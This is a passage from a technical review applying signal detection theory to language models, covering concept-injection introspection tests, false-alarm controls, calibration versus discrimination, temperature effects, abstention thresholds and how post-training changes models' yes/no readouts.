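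Control prompts also have to match in length. An earlier version of the paper relied on a control in which Qwen read a transcript and judged whether another model had received an injection. At some layers, Qwen said yes less often about the other model than about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald took this to mean that it had direct access to its own state. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that a similarly long prompt about Qwen itself also produced few yes answers.

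The models don't seem to detect which concept was injected. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, and right ones often came much later. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported detection about as often, but at later injection layers it mentioned the right concept much less. The simplest explanation is that the model detects a disturbance, and the vector then makes the concept's name more likely as the model writes. If so, Lindsey's requirement that the model name the concept correctly adds little evidence of detection.

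Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about the concept when they asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose it from a shuffled list of nine and read the model's preference at a layer near the end. With the best of 24 prompts, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". They agree with Lederman and Mahowald that this shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises that they come from an injection.

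Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect injection even in the broad sense. In the usual experiment, the trials without injection are all ordinary, so a model can succeed by noticing anything odd. They added trials with no injection but a strange prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the standard test, often called these injections. Even when the models could also choose "the text was manipulated", they failed to distinguish these trials from real injections.

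This is the same problem as testing refusals with cake recipes. A d′ from ordinary control trials measures how well a model distinguishes injection from no injection, and it is much lower when the noise trials are harder. Whether the easier ability counts as introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own states as such, while others require only that its report depend on an internal change that the text doesn't reveal.

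### What zero false alarms can show

Qwen's 53.9% comes from several thousand replies, so its z-score of 0.10 is quite precise. The false-alarm rate comes from 30 control trials with no yes answers. The corrected d′ therefore depends mostly on how many control trials the researchers happened to run:

| Control trials, all answered no | d′ with log-linear correction | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | d′ at that rate |
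|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.24 | 9.5% | 1.41 |
| 300 | 3.03 | 1.0% | 2.43 |
| 3,000 | 3.69 | 0.1% | 3.19 |

The third column gives the true false-alarm rate at which a run would still have no false alarms one time in twenty. With 30 trials, the data show only that d′ is probably above 1.4 and don't give an upper limit. The 30 trials repeated one prompt with different random seeds, so they can't show how often the model would give a false alarm if the wording changed.

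When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that the model has more introspective ability than it normally shows. The new rates give a d′ of 1.81. The original model, with its hit rate of 10.8%, would have had the same d′ if its true false-alarm rate was about 0.1%. At that rate, a test would need roughly 2,600 control trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one false alarm. So the model may have become better at detecting injections, or it may just say yes more readily.

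With open models, it is better to measure the probability of "yes" directly, over a varied set of control prompts, than to count "yes" answers. This probability is measurable even when it is as low as 0.001%.

### Pointing to the altered sentence

Forced choice avoids the yes bias. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which one it was. A push towards the word "yes" doesn't help a model choose between "3" and "7". A preference for some numbers could help on individual trials, so they put the injection in each of the ten positions in turn. A model that always answered "3" would then score 10%.

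The same model that had shown no net effect on yes/no questions picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9 under the equal-variance model. In another test, the researchers injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures come from the best of many settings, and both abilities disappeared when the injection came later than about the tenth of the model's 32 layers.

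Attention may explain how a model can identify the altered sentence without being able to say correctly whether a concept was injected. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current one. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2, every head in the next layer increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. The model may only need to give the number of the sentence that draws the most extra attention, much as it would if one sentence were in capitals.

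Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how easily a linear probe could pick the altered sentence out of nine from the activations of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a tiny part of the total, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of this training, the model reached 89.6%. The probe also scored 37.2% on a network with random weights, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

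So a large disturbance leaves a trace that almost any network of this design will carry forward. A model that reports where the disturbance occurred has learned to use that trace. This is a real ability, but it may not extend to subtler facts about the model's own processing. Reporting also depended on the injection layer. The finished model's score fell to 37.7% when the injection came at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

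Most localisation tests inject a concept on every trial, so the model always has something to find. Hahami and colleagues even began the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought". But in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) included trials with no injection and offered "none" as an answer alongside the ten possible positions. The table shows how often three small models named the right position on injection trials, and how often they answered "none" when nothing had been injected.

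| Model | Position labels | Right position | Right "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Digits in order | 48% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | Letters in order | 62% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Digits in order | 72% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Letters in order | 46% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Digits shuffled | 36% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Digits in order | 84% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Letters in order | 70% | 100% |

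Llama's false-alarm rate was 30%, 3% or 87%, depending on how the positions were labelled. When the labels changed from digits to letters, Llama named fewer correct positions and gave fewer false alarms, as it would with a stricter threshold. Adding a "none" option therefore brings back a threshold for reporting any injection, and that threshold shifts with details unrelated to the injection. Each "none" figure comes from only 30 trials, and Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that the models had located best in an earlier round.

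They also found that a group of attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the models report a position, and one or two heads in a later layer affect which position they report. Resetting the middle-layer group to its uninjected state made the models answer "none" more often, even when the later heads still carried the position.

### Small models and large ones

In the small models tested by Godet and by Hahami and colleagues, from under 1 billion to 22 billion parameters, yes/no detection was only a general shift towards yes. When the question isn't yes/no, models of 4 to 12 billion parameters can locate an injection, and they can often tell that there is none when they choose between "none" and ten positions. A reader of Godet's post ran the logit comparison on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, using single-word concepts. For some concepts the detection margin rose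 well before the control margin, and for others the two moved together.

From about 27 billion parameters upwards, the evidence for something beyond a general shift is better, but it varies with the model and the prompt:

- **Qwen2.5-72B** almost never reported an injection in Singh and colleagues' test. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' test, with the passage about introspection, its balanced accuracy was 88.6%.
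- **Llama-3.3-70B** went the other way. Its balanced accuracy was 75.2% without the passage and 37.9%, worse than guessing, with it.
- **Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3.1 32B** did poorly when Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed models with random noise instead of concepts. Most of the other models said yes at least 95.9% of the time under the strongest noise, and at most 12.6% of the time without any.

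Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models from seven families, and none did better than chance at saying whether their computation had been altered, although the information was present inside them. The test compared their answers on altered runs with their answers on sham runs, where nothing had changed, and on runs with random disturbances of similar impact. Random disturbances are much harder noise trials than untouched runs, which may partly explain why this result differs from the positive ones.

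Qwen3-235B has passed the most demanding yes/no controls so far, but only at some layers. The evidence for Claude is more limited because nobody outside Anthropic can inject vectors into it. Lindsey's control for Claude was the share of yes answers to unrelated questions. That share could stay at zero even if injection pushed all answers toward yes, because the model might start too far from yes on those questions. There is a hint of such a push in Opus 4.1's answers when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection. Injection raised yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies showed any sign of the injected concept. The model may have detected a disturbance it couldn't identify, or injection may simply have made yes more likely. Anthropic could find out by comparing how far injection shifts Claude's logit margins on the detection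 question and on control questions that start equally close to yes.

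## Temperature, confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is also a self-report, but it is easier to check than a report of an injected thought because an answer to a factual question is either right or wrong. Here, the model's right answers are the signal cases, its wrong answers are the noise cases, trusting an answer is the positive response, and the model's confidence in the answer is the evidence. However, the most common measure of confidence does not show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

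### What calibration error leaves out

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

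n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. The table compares three invented models that each get 60 of 100 questions right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 60% | 0 | .50 |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 50% on the other 50 (20 right) | .10 | .71 |
| C | 100% on every right answer, 99% on every wrong one | .40 | 1.00 |

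ECE and AUC rank these models in opposite orders. Model A has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help a user find its 40 mistakes. Model C's confidence identifies every mistake, but a user who took the 99% literally would be badly misled. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use model C's pattern to show that a model can discriminate perfectly and still be massively overconfident.

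Training can produce a model very close to model A. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained three copies of the open model OLMo 3 7B to state how likely each answer was to be right. Two copies learned to give 29% for about 99% of their answers. They were less overconfident than the original model, but the AUC of their stated confidence was .29 lower than that of the estimates Moon had used for training.

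Calibration and discrimination can also move in opposite directions. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to state its confidence more accurately on mathematics problems. ECE and AUC both improved on mathematics tests. On eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge, ECE improved from .469 to .255, but AUC worsened from .657 to .612.

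### Rescaling confidence

AUC depends only on how the confidences of right answers rank against those of wrong answers, with ties counting as half. A strictly increasing function preserves both order and ties, so applying one to every confidence leaves the AUC unchanged.

Lowering Model B's confidence from 90% to 80% and from 50% to 40% brings its ECE to zero and leaves its AUC at .71. Replacing both the 90% and the 50% with 60% gives the same ECE of zero but reduces AUC to .50.

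Temperature scaling is a popular way to recalibrate a model. It divides every logit z by the same positive number T before converting the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which reduces overconfidence without changing which option is most probable. Researchers usually choose T on a separate set of questions, for instance by minimising expected calibration error (ECE).

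With two options, the probability of the preferred one is 1/(1 + e^(−|m|/T)), where m is the logit margin. This rises with |m| at any temperature, so the answers keep their order and AUC does not change. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe this as a general property of temperature scaling, but it holds strictly only for two options. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three:

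| Question | Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −3, −3 | .576 | .411 |
| 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | .512 | .428 |

The model's confidence is higher on question 1 than on question 2 at T = 1, but lower at T = 3. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the answer's lead over its closest rival, which is 1 on question 1 and only 0.1 on question 2. At high temperatures, it depends more on the average lead over all the rivals, which is 1 on question 1 and 1.55 on question 2.

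In practice this reordering is usually slight. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three image classifiers, ECE improved each time, but the ranking of answers by confidence barely improved. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the ranking much more, because it added new information about each image.

### Sampling at different temperatures

Temperature also controls how randomly a model writes. Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence attached to a fixed answer. Sampling uses the same formula, but the model draws its next word from the resulting probabilities, so the temperature can change the answer. If the model is choosing between two words whose logits differ by 2, it picks the higher-scoring word 73% of the time at T = 2, 88% at T = 1 and practically always at T = 0.1.

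Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether sampling temperature acts like a criterion shift. In experiments with people, changing the payoffs or telling participants how common signal cases are can move the criterion and should leave sensitivity unchanged. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperature would also move only the criterion, with negligible changes in AUC (at most .016).

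The study tested three open models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers in total. The evidence for each answer was the average log-probability of its tokens. The table gives results for the 5,000 questions that came from TriviaQA.

| Model | AUC, T = 0.1 | AUC, T = 1 | AUC, T = 2 | c, T = 0.1 | c, T = 2 |
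|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | .738 | .773 | .809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | .620 | .713 | .764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | .751 | .836 | .857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

The criterion rose, as Cacioli had predicted. But AUC rose too, by .071 to .146 across the models and question sets, while accuracy fell. Llama-3-8B-Base got 59.2% of the trivia questions right at the lowest temperature and 33.6% at the highest.

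Here c describes where a cutoff on the log-probability scale falls relative to the answers. At higher temperatures, a model draws less probable words more often, so fewer of its answers, right or wrong, would clear a fixed cutoff. The rise in c therefore does not show that the models became more cautious, because their output included no decision about whether to trust an answer.

### A higher AUC without more knowledge

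Cacioli concludes that the models' knowledge did not improve and that temperature only spread out the log-probabilities of their answers. This can raise AUC, for example by adding mistakes that are easy to spot.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at a low temperature, with an AUC of .75. At a high temperature, 25 of the right answers turn into wrong ones because the model drew an unlikely word. These new errors have very low log-probabilities, and each ranks below 98% of the remaining right answers. If the old errors rank as they did before, the new AUC is

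(40 × .75 + 25 × .98)/65 = .84

Accuracy has dropped from 60% to 35%, and the model is no better at recognising the 40 errors it made at first. The result resembles that of Llama-3-8B-Base. In the earlier comparisons of refusals or tool calls, the researcher fixed which cases were signal and which were noise. Here the intervention changed the cases, so the two AUCs are computed on different sets of answers. A fairer test would collect one set of answers and score it under every setting.

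A cautious system prompt may have caused the reverse effect. It made the two instruct models refuse 8.0% and 10.6% of questions and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The criterion, c, also fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.11, although caution should raise it. If a model declines the questions it is least sure of, its most obvious errors disappear, and the remaining errors are harder to tell from right answers. These errors also have higher log-probabilities on average, which would lower c.

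The AUC of confidence also depends on how hard the original task is. In a yes/no task, a model with a high d′ has strong evidence on most cases and makes most of its errors on close ones, which makes the errors easier to recognise. Servajean and Servajean tested three models on three such tasks and found a correlation of .9 between d′ and AUC. They recommend meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ shows how much of the available evidence the ratings use, which was about 65% to 90%. Mistral-Medium's ratings on whether a sentence was spoken or written had a higher ratio but a lower AUC than DeepSeek's ratings on whether a sentence was positive or negative.

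Cacioli's questions have no yes/no decision underneath them, so meta-d′ does not apply there.

### How firm the measurements are

Cacioli also reported that the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. The slope of the ROC curve in z units, which would be 1 if the spreads were equal, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 in the first study. At slopes that low, a stricter cutoff alone would noticeably raise d′.

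Scoring errors cast doubt on these slopes. A manual check found that the automatic scorer, which compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, missed 30.1% of the right answers, often because they were wordy or the list was incomplete. Cacioli first argued that this lowered every sensitivity estimate in the same way, so comparisons were still valid. But a follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), found that the scorer missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. The table compares the results at T = 1 on the trivia questions.

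| Model | Slope: first study | Slope: follow-up, old labels | Slope: follow-up, corrected labels | AUC: first study | AUC: follow-up, old labels | AUC: follow-up, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 | .773 | .831 | .833 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 | .713 | .855 | .792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 | .836 | .839 | .847 |

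With the corrected labels, the base model's slope is above 1, so the evidence varies more for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Most of the change in the slopes appeared before Cacioli corrected the labels, so the scorer can't be the main cause. A more likely cause is how the first study drew its ROC curves. It sorted log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, and many answers can fall into a few bins near the top. Answers in the same bin count as ties, which pull AUC towards .5. The follow-up used bins with equal numbers of answers.

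Crowding should be worst at low temperatures, where most answers have high log-probabilities, so it may also have caused part of the rise in AUC. Cacioli reported that AUC was robust to the choice of bins, but this is hard to reconcile with the increase in Mistral's AUC from .713 to .855 on the same data.

The follow-up's temperature results support the same conclusion. The study added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and measured the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that its log-probability removes. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1, this share varied by less than .03 for the three instruct models, while accuracy fell. It varied by .103 for Llama-3-8B-Base, whose log-probabilities became clearly more informative as its accuracy dropped. The claim that temperature changes measured sensitivity is therefore well supported only for the base model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty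 Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), the effect of sampling temperature on AUC also varied across question sets.

In Cacioli's comparison of the base and instruct Llama models at T = 1, their sensitivities differed by only 0.055 in d_a (the version of d′ for unequal spreads), while their criteria differed by 0.480, with the instruct model's lower. Cacioli suggests that instruction tuning mainly changed how readily the model is confident. However, when the models chose from four answers, the instruct model scored 97.5% and the base model 80.4%, which correspond to d′ values of 3.31 and 1.91. The base model may have struggled with the format, and picking an answer is a different task from judging one's own. Still, the small difference in d_a does not establish that the two models discriminate equally well in general.

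Another problem is that log-probability reflects fluency as well as truth. Cacioli found that the correct answers from the answer lists mostly had lower log-probabilities than the models' own wrong answers, with d_a close to zero. Comparing the same correct answers with randomly chosen wrong answers gave a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. The models had some information about which answers were true, but they could assign as much probability to a mistake in their own words as to a correct answer worded by someone else.

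### Telling a model what a wrong answer costs

Even imperfect confidence is useful if a system can decline to answer when it is unsure. In Cacioli's follow-up, keeping only the half of answers with the highest log-probabilities raised Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%. The right cutoff depends on how bad a wrong answer is, and a model should be able to adjust its cutoff when a user explains this.

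Moon tested a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues had proposed for prompts. The model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t. The threshold is the same if abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points when t is .75. If answering is treated as the positive response, a higher t should raise the criterion.

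The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. Some prompts stated only the rule, while others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained. The last row is for a procedure in which Moon made each model answer every question, then withheld the answers whose estimated probability of being right was t or lower.

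| Method | t = .5 | t = .75 | t = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and "I abstain" line | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Threshold applied outside the model | 54% | 83% | 96% |

Offering the models the words "I abstain" had a very large effect on their behaviour, whereas changing the stakes had almost none. With the rule alone, the models abstained slightly less when abstaining earned more. They also declined some questions at one value of t and answered them at a higher one, which a model that followed the rule with fixed beliefs would not do. This happened on up to 40% of questions, depending on the model.

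Abstention rates above 90% leave little room to rise, so the second row alone proves little. But the rate had plenty of room to rise with the rule alone. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the "I abstain" line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points as t went from .5 to .9. Abstaining on nearly everything could also be consistent if a model believed that almost none of its answers had an even chance of being right, but Moon's estimates contradict such a belief. At t = .5, 46% of answers passed the outside threshold, and 71% of those were right.

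### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no reliable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon therefore showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 80%, for example, the model should give the answer when t is .5 and abstain when t is .9.

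For stated probabilities from 60% to 85%, Moon calculated how much less likely the models were to give the answer at the higher t than at the lower one. Moon then subtracted any similar change at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the right decision is the same at both values of t. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored t would score 0. The average score was 0.037.

The test doesn't show exactly where the models went wrong. Two of the four model families gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated probability, so they may have applied the threshold to a number other than the stated one. A model that responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold would also score well below 1. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the probabilities, the average score rose to 0.182.

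Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters), did better with a supplied probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 respectively. But when they had to decide about their own answers with the "I abstain" line, raising t from .5 to .9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could partly apply a threshold to a number in the prompt, but this did not carry over to ordinary questions.

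### Setting the threshold outside the model

Applying the threshold t outside the model guarantees that the model answers no more often as t rises. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, took the probability it gave to "True", and recalibrated that probability using questions with known answers. At t = .5, applying the threshold to the recalibrated probability scored 0.067 points more per question than using the prompt with the "I abstain" line. At t = .75, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

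A threshold of .75 withholds the answers it should only if confidence is calibrated, so that a confidence of .75 means a 75% chance of being right. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, which asks about more obscure things, the models answered too many questions at t = .75. They scored 0.071 points lower than with the "I abstain" line, and lower than if they had never answered.

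Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to decide for itself whether to answer, using examples at t = .5 and t = .9. The model then answered 31% of questions at .5 but only 17% at .3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds corrected this, and the model answered 64% of questions at .3, 27% at .5 and 5% at .75. But when Moon added an unrelated instruction before the question, "Keep your reply to a few words", the model stopped applying the threshold and answered 93% of questions at .75.

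### Larger models and the direction of risk

Servajean and Servajean found more flexibility in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it was spoken or written, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Some prompts included a warning that one of the two answers carried a high risk. Each condition had at least 10,000 sentences.

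In most comparisons the criterion moved away from the risky answer, most clearly for GPT-5. With the second answer as the positive response, GPT-5's c was below −0.6 on every task when the first answer was risky and above +0.6 when the second answer was. Discrimination mostly stayed the same, but on the deleted-word task GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between the prompt with no warning and one of the prompts with a warning, so the warning did not always shift the criterion alone.

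These prompts specified which error to avoid but not how serious it was, so the experiment shows that the models moved their thresholds in the right direction, but not whether they moved them by the right amount. Moon recounts results from Kalai and colleagues in which models got the direction right but not the amount. Four frontier models abstained more often as t rose, but at t = .75 and t = .9 all four scored lower than they would have by never answering.

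## Post-training: what a model represents and what it answers

Language models learn to predict text in pretraining, and post-training then turns them into assistants. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Later stages reward better answers. When Cacioli compared a base model with its instruct version on factual questions, the two differed mainly in their criterion. But post-training could also change how a model turns the information in its activations into an answer.

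When a model answers yes/no questions badly, researchers can look for the fault by comparing how well a probe and the logit margin each separate the cases. The table extends a diagnostic from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) to include margins that rank the cases backwards.

| Fault | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | Would moving the threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
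| Information missing | near .5 | near .5 | No |
| Information present but unused | high | near .5 | No |
| Threshold misplaced | high | high | Yes |
| Information read out in reverse | high | below .5 | No |

Villuri and colleagues found mostly misplaced thresholds. A study published two months later found answers that often ran in reverse.

### A model that answered yes every time

Villuri and colleagues gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, and asked whether each problem's conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually one that reversed its meaning. The model answered yes to all 1,200, so its hit and false-alarm rates were both 100% and its accuracy was 50%. A d′ calculated from these rates is zero.

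The logit margins were far more informative, separating valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of .887, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. But every margin was positive, and they averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model never answered no. A probe on the model's activations did better still, with an AUC of .964. The problems used 30 logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on one it had not seen in training.

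They then raised the threshold for a yes from a margin of zero to about 2.93, choosing the value on 29 structures and testing it on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. With a d′ of 1.72 and equal spreads, the highest possible accuracy is Φ(0.86), or 80.5%, so changing the threshold alone achieved practically all the accuracy possible from the margins. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

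The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the activations contained some information that the margin did not reflect. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered raised its accuracy to 90.2%, which changing the threshold could not have done.

The probe's score overstates how much logic the model had worked out. Without the premises, a probe still scored .817, probably because many of the edited conclusions sounded implausible on their own. Better evidence comes from invalid conclusions that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, where the AUC was .592 without the premises and .915 with them.

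A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the errors with an AUC above .98 in all five model variants, but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong.

### The prompt sets the threshold

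Villuri and colleagues tested five models with three wordings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and both orders of the options, for a total of 120 combinations. In the 90 combinations whose labels had a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −.93). When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, however well the margins ranked the conclusions.

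Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a threshold outside the range of the data always gives the same answer. More informatively, accuracy varied two to eight times as much across prompts as the margins' AUC did. Giving each prompt its own constant reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2. But the constant has to suit the prompt. For Qwen3-0.6B, a constant fitted to one wording gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on another whose offset differed by two standard deviations.

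Worked examples had much the same effect as the constant. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and its accuracy rose to 81.9%, but its AUC rose only from .880 to .893. A researcher who saw only the accuracy could easily have concluded that the examples had taught the model logic.

Post-training did not create this offset. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, with an AUC of .91, while the base version of Qwen3-4B had almost no offset. The base and post-trained versions received prompts in different formats, so it is unclear whether post-training made the small model's offset worse.

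The threshold explanation fails when the answer labels are arbitrary. Villuri and colleagues told the models to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it did not. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's AUC dropped to .03 (d′ of about −2.7). The margins still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but they favoured the wrong letter. Adding a constant to the margins left accuracy at about 50%. Swapping the letters would have fixed the problem, but a developer would need labelled examples to know that the letters were reversed.

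### Why d′ below zero is not a response bias

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found reversed margins on a question with ordinary answers, which was whether a person or an AI had written a text. The study compared six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. It used three sets of German texts:

- **Chats:** 300 messages cut to 25 words, 61 by students and 239 by AI models imitating a private group chat.
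- **Newspaper:** 103 segments, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by AI.
- **Textbooks:** 238 chapter summaries, half from the books themselves and half by AI.

"AI" is the positive response here, and the AI texts are the signal cases. Laubrock measured each model's margin for "AI" over "human", averaged it over both orders of the options, and calculated d′ from the AUC as √2 × z(AUC).

Probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well or better, so the clues were mostly ordinary differences in vocabulary and style. The models' own answers reflected these differences only weakly, and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, or an AUC of about .24. This means that for a random pair of one human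 and one AI segment, the model leans more towards "AI" on the human one about 76% of the time.

A response bias can't produce an AUC well below .5, because it shifts every margin equally and so leaves the order of the texts, and the AUC, unchanged. The AUC falls that low only if something more common in AI texts pushes the margin towards "human".

The argument depends on calculating d′ from the AUC. If the signal and noise distributions have unequal spreads, the choice of threshold alone can make a d′ calculated from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate negative. Suppose the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the signal has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. A threshold of −2 gives a hit rate of .952 and a false-alarm rate of .977, so d′ is −0.33, even though the AUC is .61 and the signal therefore exceeds the noise more often than not.

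In experiments with people, a negative d′ usually has a more ordinary explanation. *Suppression of Face Perception during Saccadic Eye Movements*, in which four participants scored below zero, mentions mixed-up response buttons and sampling error. Neither is likely to explain all of Laubrock's results, because Laubrock checked the labels of the chats, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 judged the chats below chance with all three prompts in the study.

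The models seem to have relied on the wrong clues. On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students'. Laubrock suggests the models may have learned an outdated picture of AI writing as stiff and formal.

The clues also differ between kinds of text. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it to the chats, the probe ranked the chats backwards too, with a d′ of about −0.5 in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. A model with a negative d′ may therefore be applying the same clues to every text, and be right on one set and wrong on another, rather than working out the right answer and giving the opposite. Reversing the answers would help Qwen3 on the newspaper segments but hurt Gemma 3 12B on the textbooks, so it would not be a safe remedy.

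### How much post-training changed

Laubrock gave both versions of each model the same plain prompt to isolate the effect of post-training. The table shows the d′ of each version's answers.

| Model | Chats: base | Chats: post-trained | Newspaper: base | Newspaper: post-trained | Textbooks: base | Textbooks: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 | −0.72 | 0.48 | −0.34 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
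| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 | −0.81 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 | −0.80 | −0.36 | −1.01 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 | 0.28 | −0.14 | −0.45 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 | −0.70 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.39 |

The average change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11), with each of the six models counted once. Every model's average fell, but OLMo 2's and OLMo 3's fell by 0.10 or less. The increase for OLMo 3 on the textbooks is doubtful, because that model assigned only about 30% of its probability to the two answer words.

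A lower d′ does not always mean that the answers depended less on the text. In 11 of the 18 comparisons, d′ ended up further from zero than it began, and in eight of those it was negative. In those eight, post-training seems to have made the answers depend more on the text, but in the wrong direction.

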